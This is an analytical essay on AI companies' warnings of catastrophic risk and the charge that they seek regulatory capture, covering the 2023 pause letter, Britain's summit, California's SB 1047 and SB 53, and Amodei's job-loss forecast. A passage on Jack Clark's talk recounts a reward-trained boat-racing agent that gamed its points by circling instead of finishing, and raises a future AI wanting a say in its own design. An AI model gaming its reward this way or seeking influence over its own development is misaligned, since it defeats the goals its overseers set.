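Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings attracted the funding. They can't rule out that the warnings helped, since nobody knows how much investors would have spent without them. Even if they did, richer companies could spend more on fixing present faults as well as on building new models.

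Executives did have a prominent voice in 2023, and two of the three witnesses at the May hearing worked for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down the risks, so their prominence needs no special explanation. Kayser-Bril also notes that tobacco companies played down their risks, but concludes that AI companies exaggerate theirs because exaggeration now benefits them more. The claim about self-regulation does not fit Altman's testimony, in which he asked for an agency with the power to put companies out of business. Nature's complaint about who gets heard is stronger. Many of the extinction statement's signatories were professors, but few were workers, tenants or job applicants whom algorithms already affect.

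The evidence on whether companies steered discussion towards the future is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from Gemini "unacceptable" in 2024 and withdrew the feature, but this shows only that a company will react to public embarrassment. The Senate hearing is a better test, because an AI leader and lawmakers were setting an agenda together. They spent most of it on elections, jobs, privacy, children and local news. Near the end, Altman said that they had mostly discussed current risks and that this was appropriate, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Even if the critics are wrong about what was discussed, they have a point about the remedy, because the one large new institution Altman proposed was meant for future models.

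In the United States, the legislative record goes against the objection. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as extreme dangers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The critics' best example is Britain, where the government built its 2023 summit around the most advanced models. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups protested in an open letter that the people most affected by AI had been left on the margins. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming more than on local air pollution. Their answer accounts for the summit's subject, but it doesn't explain the choice of whom to invite.

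The objection also depends on attention being limited, so that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. Later survey experiments also found that people who read about catastrophic risks worried no less about immediate ones. Still, ChatGPT might have raised interest in present harms even further if people had not also been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, for instance between removing bias from training data and researching how to control future systems.

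The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the objection. Warnings about the future gave executives a flattering role and helped shape some official events, especially in Britain, but there is little sign that they stopped lawmakers from acting on present harms.

### Why the signatories did not wait

FLI began its reply to critics by admitting that it might be wrong about AGI. But it argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right, and said it knew of no natural law that made such systems impossible. It denied ignoring present harms and listed its support for the AI Act and for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. As a precedent, it cited the scientists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The comparison is useful, but it flatters the letter's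 signers, because those scientists stopped their own work, when few companies had money at stake, while most of the signers were asking others to stop.

Hinton spoke out because he had changed his mind about how soon AI might become smarter than people. He told the New York Times that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He did not sign the pause letter, because he thought that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would carry on. He therefore had no ready solution when he left Google, and he said so. A person can reasonably warn of a danger before knowing how to prevent it, though critics sometimes treat Hinton's lack of a solution as a weakness.

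Bengio made the fuller argument. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He explained on his blog that he would probably not have signed a year earlier, before AI progress surprised him. In July he told the same Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once placed decades or even centuries away, might now arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. The short end of that range worried him most, because scientists and governments would probably need more than five years to prepare. If that is right, people who wait for settled evidence will not have enough time to act on it.

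Hendrycks made the same argument from history in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that most people had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that engineers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that this approach might fail with some AI systems because "you only have one shot at getting something right".

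These are good reasons to raise a possible harm early and to pay for research, testing and planning, which would be useful under many forecasts. They are weaker reasons to adopt any particular remedy. A six-month pause could have given the laboratories time to agree on rules, or only delayed the same race until the autumn. Bengio's uncertainty about dates makes early preparation sensible, but it also makes it hard to say when a pause would do the most good.

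### What governments did next

Some officials cited the warnings as a reason to act. In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter by calling on Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared its concern about the speed of progress. In September, von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech. Kayser-Bril adds that moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. FLI also credits its letter with helping UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, press governments on AI ethics, though this is FLI's own account.

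The connection between the warnings and government action is clearest in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and his government said they discussed existential threats, among other subjects. Two weeks later he announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech the week before it opened, he quoted the extinction statement but told people not to lose sleep over the danger. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an institute to test such models, and the governments commissioned the international safety report that Bengio has chaired since. The warnings were not Sunak's only motive, because he also wanted Britain to lead in AI.

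The American order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is harder to trace to the warnings. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. These rules resembled FLI's idea of a computing threshold and Altman's call for testing, but the order did not create a licence and does not mention the letters or the hearing. It grew partly out of older government work on AI and civil rights, and promises that leading companies had made to the White House in July. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as its villain. The warnings may well have helped, but the public record shows only that the order came after them.

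President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Altman's emphasis had also changed by the time he returned to the Senate that May. Fortune (2025) reported that, at a hearing about beating China, he stressed the importance of not letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI down. In 2023 he had also mentioned the risk of falling behind China, but as one danger of a licensing agency he was asking Congress to create.

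### OpenAI in Brussels

While Altman was asking Washington for rules, OpenAI was trying to soften those in Europe, TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The draft AI Act attached heavy duties to that label, including documentation and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and gave their makers a separate set of duties instead. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter treatment, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

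OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the Act's aims. The paper also predated ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings. But on 24 May, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI asked for strict rules on future models in a country where no such bill was close to passing, and resisted duties on existing models where a law was nearly finished. This is the best evidence for the critics' suspicion, stronger than anything in the wording of the warnings. Altman could honestly defend both positions if he believed that current systems were fairly safe and later ones would not be. But a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little would have done the same. Supporting a demanding rule that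 was about to apply to OpenAI's own products would have been more convincing evidence of sincerity.

### What became of the pause

No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Senator Cory Booker had said at the May hearing, "Nobody's pausing." If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 for a while, but it was following its own schedule. Google continued developing Gemini and in December 2023 presented the largest version as stronger than GPT-4. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the letter had made companies a little more careful, but conceded that this was impossible to know.

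Kayser-Bril writes that none of the executives who signed kept to the plan, and treats this as proof of duplicity. Musk is the obvious target, since he founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and released its first Grok model in November. By xAI's account, that model was weaker than GPT-4, so training it did not break the letter's terms, though it did add another competitor to the race that Musk had asked the others to leave.

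FLI had not forecast a catastrophe within those six months, so the fact that none occurred is very little evidence against its warning. Its proposed remedy, the pause, did fail, and FLI has since changed what it asks for. Its 2025 statement, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. That demand is much stricter than the letter's, but it replaces a fixed period with conditions, a change Altman had argued for when he criticized the pause in his Senate testimony.

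## California's AI safety bills and the charge of regulatory capture, 2024 to 2025

Congress never enacted the licences that Altman asked for in 2023, but California came much closer to binding the companies. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which dealt with the kind of catastrophe that AI leaders had been warning about. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. The companies' letters to lawmakers about the details are public, so the two bills allow a closer look at the charge of regulatory capture than the 2023 warnings did.

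### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for operations. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the adapted model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

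The bill named the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same amount of harm from an AI model that acts with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
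- other harms of comparable severity.

Human extinction does not appear on the list. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan describing their tests and the conditions for a shutdown. They had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

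The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages. To decide whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the court would consider its safety plan and how it compared with those of companies with similar models. A developer would not have broken the law merely because somebody misused its model.

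### Supporters and opponents

Fortune (2024) reported that lobbying grew fierce after the bill passed the state Senate in May by 32 votes to 1. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet image collection helped start the deep-learning boom. Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would most harm those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants, such as public institutions. Nine days later, Bengio defended it in Fortune (2024) as "positive and reasonable". Marcus told Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill called for reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms and did not require developers to predict every use of a model.

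The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, led much of the opposition. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". He argued that large companies with many lawyers could shape its definitions, while start-ups and academics could not afford to comply. He dismissed the safety concerns as largely science fiction and wanted the law to punish people who misuse models rather than hold developers liable.

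Some opponents also made frightening claims. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, start-ups wrote in a letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic. Early drafts did treat lying to a new state agency as the crime of perjury, but the legislature later removed that provision. No draft would have jailed an honest developer for failing to foresee misuse.

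Critics of the "kill switch" had a stronger case at first, because a company that lets anyone download its model cannot switch off the copies. The final text addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

### What the companies had said, and what they asked for

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company whose lobbying did not match its warnings. Altman had signed the extinction statement and called for licences, but OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in August 2024 that it opposed SB 1047 because the federal government should handle dangers to national security, and because the bill might drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since the letter objected to state agencies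 enforcing rules about weapons but not to the tests or the safety plans themselves.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable in principle. But the three bills in Congress that it said it supported dealt with a government testing institute, research computing and education, and by OpenAI's own description none of them put duties on developers. In the letter, OpenAI also suggested that states work on biased hiring and deepfakes. It was directing lawmakers towards present harms and away from a bill about catastrophe, which is the reverse of what the distraction objection would predict.

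Two former OpenAI employees thought the company's opposition to SB 1047 was in bad faith. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They accused OpenAI of fear-mongering about an exodus from California, and pointed out that it had talked of leaving Europe over the AI Act but had stayed.

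In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as it stood and listed the changes it wanted. The largest was to drop "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a company over a weak safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to be liable if a catastrophe happened and their plan had been poor. It also asked the legislature to abolish the proposed state agency, narrow the protection for whistleblowers, and give companies 15 days to report incidents.

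The legislature accepted many of these requests, including the one to abolish the agency, but kept the 72-hour deadline. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic also warned that AI could be seriously misused, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". A company that believed this might have pushed harder for the bill, but Anthropic did accept legal duties that it could have avoided by staying silent or opposing it.

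Google, whose AI chief Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta's opposition was more consistent, since none of its leaders had signed the statement. *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, in the Washington Examiner, reports Meta's complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" and put unrealistic duties on companies that share their models openly. Musk said that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, although it could have applied to his own company, xAI. His support for the bill was more consistent with his signing of the pause letter than his founding of xAI had been.

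### The veto

Both houses passed the final bill at the end of August. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting or for important decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

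He rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He wrote that there was a problem to solve, and that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not act. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe.

Newsom's point about small models is a better reason to extend the bill than to leave the largest models without rules. His point about risky settings applies better to a lending or hiring program than to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model is dangerous wherever people can use it. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry had campaigned hard for a veto, but it is unclear from his message how much that influenced him.

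Newsom then asked Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to lead a group of experts on future rules. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

### SB 53

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, using the group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the approach as "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

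| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
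| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents. The California Assembly's analysis called it "very light-touch" because it sets no standard that a safety plan must meet. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The definition of catastrophe comes from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the penalty cap comes from a summary by PolicyRisk.

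SB 53, like SB 1047, identifies dangerous models by the computing used to train them, though it adds a revenue test. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it missed small, specialised models, therefore applies to SB 53 as well. He could accept this flaw in SB 53 because a law that mostly requires disclosure does less damage if it covers the wrong models.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Other parts of the industry lobbied to weaken it, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that provisions on safety and liability were dropped after the lobbying. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies its law will affect AI rules around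 the world.

In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's systems, and that Wiener regarded this as a mistake. Congress may override the state laws. A bipartisan draft would block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody has formally introduced it.

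### "Appropriate fear" and the reply from the White House

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley (*Import AI 431*, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

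Clark gave two main reasons for his fear. The first was that developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. At OpenAI in 2016, he and Amodei had described a program they trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program never finished the race because it earned more points by driving its boat in circles and hitting the same targets, even as the boat caught fire. Clark thought a language model rewarded for seeming helpful posed the same problem. The second reason was that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors. He said AI was not yet improving itself, but he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its own design.

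Clark called himself an optimist about solving the problem, though he said "success isn’t certain", and he gave no probability or date for a catastrophe. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and other members of the public. He then wanted these people to force the companies to publish data on jobs, on mental health and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. He named no bill and did not ask for licences.

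A suspicious reader can also find support in Clark's talk. He praised Anthropic's newest model as excellent at coding shortly before describing it as a thing coming to life in the dark. He also predicted a crisis and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". People often say this about politics, but it is awkward for a company's policy chief to say it while frightening people.

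David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo pointed to Sacks's own interests as a technology investor. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his own firm had invested in it, Fortune (2025) reported.

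A week later, Amodei (2025) published Anthropic's full reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". Anthropic preferred one national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

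Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it, although few companies that small could afford the training. He also answered only half of what Sacks said. He discussed capture in detail but hardly mentioned the fears in Clark's talk, and he spent much of the statement listing points of agreement with President Trump. At the time Anthropic held a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, so a quarrel with the White House was a financial risk.

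### The capture argument, step by step

Sacks did not set out his argument in full. It holds only if four things are true, and different evidence would confirm each.

1. *The company warns of a catastrophe, and lawmakers act on the warning.* They would cite the company, or would not have acted without it.
2. *The company proposes or supports rules.* Its letters and draft amendments would show what it wanted, and for whom.
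3. *The rules cost its rivals more than they cost the company.* The definitions in the law show which firms it covers, and spending on compliance can be compared with revenue.
4. *The company gains more than it spends.* Fewer rivals would enter the market, or investors would avoid them, after the law took effect and for no other reason.

Calling this a "strategy" adds a claim about intention. Internal documents would be the best evidence of that intention, and neither Sacks nor Andreessen Horowitz has produced any.

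It is hard to see how Anthropic was "principally responsible" for California's interest in AI safety. Anthropic did warn about the risks, but lawmakers had other sources. Hinton and Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, while Anthropic told the legislature in July 2024 that it could not support the bill. SB 53 grew out of a report by a group that Newsom had appointed and that one of SB 1047's opponents helped to lead.

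The second point has more merit. Anthropic helped to shape both bills, and it has since announced that it is hiring Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led Newsom's expert group with Li and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The hiring came after SB 53 passed and doesn't show that he favoured the company, but critics of regulatory capture have long worried about such moves. Nearly all of Anthropic's requests in 2024, however, loosened the bill for its competitors as much as for itself. A company trying to burden its rivals would probably have asked for a lower threshold or a licensing requirement. One request does fit the suspicion, because Anthropic wanted courts to judge a company's safety plan partly by industry practice, and newcomers would have had to match existing plans written mostly by the leading companies, including Anthropic.

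On the third point, Midha argued that SB 1047 would soon catch small developers, because better methods would let their models match the giants' with far fewer operations. But the bill did not cover models that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they were, which was Newsom's complaint. Cheaper chips could have let small developers reach 10²⁶ operations, but the bill's $100 million cost condition would still have excluded them. Midha also asked whether salaries and data counted towards that cost, but the final text counted only computing.

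SB 53 protects small firms further. If complying with it cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.07 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. The capture argument is right that fixed costs burden smaller companies more, but 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to keep anyone out of a market where a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic probably gains in a smaller way, because SB 53 makes its competitors pay for safety plans like the one it had already published voluntarily.

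The critics' strongest argument concerns open models. Under SB 1047, Meta would have had to take reasonable care over altered copies of its models, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Meta might have stopped giving its models away as a result. That would have hurt start-ups that built products on them, even though the bill did not cover start-ups, and companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, might have gained customers. But most of the largest firms did not want the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Transformer found that no Big Tech company publicly supported it.

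There is no good evidence yet on the fourth point. SB 1047 never took effect. Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in the nine months before October 2025, when SB 53 was not in force, so the law cannot explain that growth.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Political spending is further evidence of what the industry wants. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began with more than $100 million in commitments and opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill. Meta set up its own committees, including one for California. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million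 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Anthropic's gift was therefore at most a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. This is evidence against the idea that the AI industry as a whole uses fear to obtain regulation, since the larger sums went towards preventing it. It does not clear Anthropic, which was also paying to influence the rules it would have to follow. Blocking rules can also be a form of capture. An industry that spends $100 million to defeat the people who write safety laws is shaping regulation to serve itself, just as it would be if it wrote the laws.

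### A warning can be both profitable and true

Proof that Anthropic had planned all four steps would not settle whether AI could help a terrorist make a weapon. The economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink. With AI, the same company may play both parts, which makes its motives harder to separate but does not affect whether the danger is real.

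Motives do matter when outsiders have to take a speaker's word. Anthropic based its 2024 warning of serious misuse partly on tests with specialists in biological and computer security. Readers who could not check those tests had reason to give the warning less weight because Anthropic had a product to sell, and to give more weight to Bengio, who did not. The period Anthropic named runs until August 2027, but the company warned only of a potential for misuse, so the absence of serious misuse by then would not refute the warning.

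The same rule protects the bills' opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had investments to defend when it criticised the computing threshold, but Newsom, whose job was to weigh the whole state's interests, came to share some of the firm's doubts. Sacks was also an investor. In September 2026 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they believed their warnings.

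## The forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote after interviewing him, first reported the warning on 28 May, a few months before David Sacks accused Amodei's company, Anthropic, of fear-mongering.

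Those figures are the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei's closest direct quote describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters called this one very possible scenario in his mind, but he gave no probability.

Amodei has since treated his claim that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as a forecast, although, read literally, no outcome could disprove it. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had "predicted that AI could displace half" of these jobs, and later in the essay he described them as "disrupted". That is a weaker term than "wiped out", because a disrupted job may still exist in a changed form.

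### Scoring the forecast

Counting from publication, the forecast's window opened on 28 May 2026 and closes on 28 May 2030, about three and a half years from now. Amodei repeated "1–5 years" in January 2026 without saying whether he was counting from then. If he was, the window would close in January 2031. The original date is fairer to use, because otherwise each repetition would extend the deadline.

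US statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so scoring the forecast requires some judgement. It would count as a hit if, by May 2030, about half of those jobs were gone, mainly because of AI, and unemployment was at least 10 percent. A loss of at least a quarter of the jobs, mainly because of AI, would be a partial hit. That would fall well short of what Amodei described, but it would still be a severe blow to young workers and a good reason to have warned them. Any smaller loss would be a miss, as would a recession that raised unemployment to 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI.

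### How the message changed

Amodei's tone softened in May 2026, when he appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI does 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people do the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways.

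Lichtenberg had suggested that Amodei might have softened his message in May because alarm had begun to hurt Anthropic politically, but a month later Amodei was more pessimistic again. In a policy essay that Business Today (2026) quoted, he wrote that AI might cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever governments did, because of the way it copies human thinking. He wanted society to do everything it could to prevent this.

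In September Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | White-collar employment | Workers' share of income (now about 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | Little change | Little change | 59.4% |
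| Substantial | +8.3% | 4.6% | Down about 4% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | Down more than 20% | 45.2% |

Among the scenarios that economists at Amodei's own company modelled, only the extreme one reaches even the bottom of his range for unemployment. It assumes that AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work and creates almost no new tasks for them, probably because AI systems have begun to improve themselves. Some outside economists who reviewed a draft thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible. The model leaves out recessions, so unemployment could go higher than any of these figures.

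### Would more productive workers keep their jobs?

Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. The usual correction is the Jevons argument that when a lawyer can do more in a day, legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and law firms may need as many lawyers as before.

A little arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the work in an occupation and people do the rest. Each worker can then produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much, and the number of workers that employers need changes as follows:

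workers after / workers before = *D* × (1 − *a*),

where *D* is the factor by which demand for the work grows. If AI does 90 percent, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. If it grows fourfold, employers need only 40 percent of the workers. If AI does everything, no growth in demand will help.

Amodei accepts that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. In his January essay he describes how farm machinery first made farmers more productive and later replaced most of them, and how people then moved to factories and later to offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It affects finance, law and consulting at the same time, so someone who loses a job in one can't easily move to another. Its abilities are rising from the level of the least able workers towards that of the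 most able, and ability is harder to change than skill. And when users find a gap in what AI can do, companies train the next model to fill it, often within months. In terms of the formula, he expects *a* to rise towards 1 in many occupations at once, before *D* has time to grow.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, puts more weight on the tasks Claude does not handle. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his July 2026 essay, in which he found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue where Claude handles every task. People who know their field also get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes, so it tends to make their expertise more valuable. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He and Amodei could both be right, since the forecast runs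 until 2030, but nearly all of the job losses would then have to come in less than three years.

Other economists expected much less from the technology itself. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would profitably take over only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. He relied on studies of models that are now several generations old, so his figure may prove too low. Yann LeCun has said that AI will not put large numbers of people out of work permanently, and that people should listen to economists on the subject, not AI researchers. His advice is sensible up to a point, since computer scientists have no special knowledge of how employers behave. But economists who reason from earlier technologies, such as tractors and the internet, have to assume that AI will resemble them.

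### Huang's complaint, and the reply that people need time

Jensen Huang attacked the forecast within weeks, saying at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accused Amodei of presenting AI as so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang accepted that some jobs would disappear, but expected more productive companies to hire more people.

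Huang returned to the subject in July 2026, in an interview with Mike Allen, one of the two reporters who had published Amodei's forecast. According to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026), he said, without naming anyone, that the warnings had done their job and that the industry should now go by the facts, one of which was that the feared mass job cuts had not happened. He was right about the facts, but the period covered by the forecast had begun only eight weeks earlier, so they were little evidence of whether it would prove correct. By saying that the warnings had done their job, he also presumably accepted that they had a purpose. Huang's stake in chip sales gives him a reason to prefer a calmer public.

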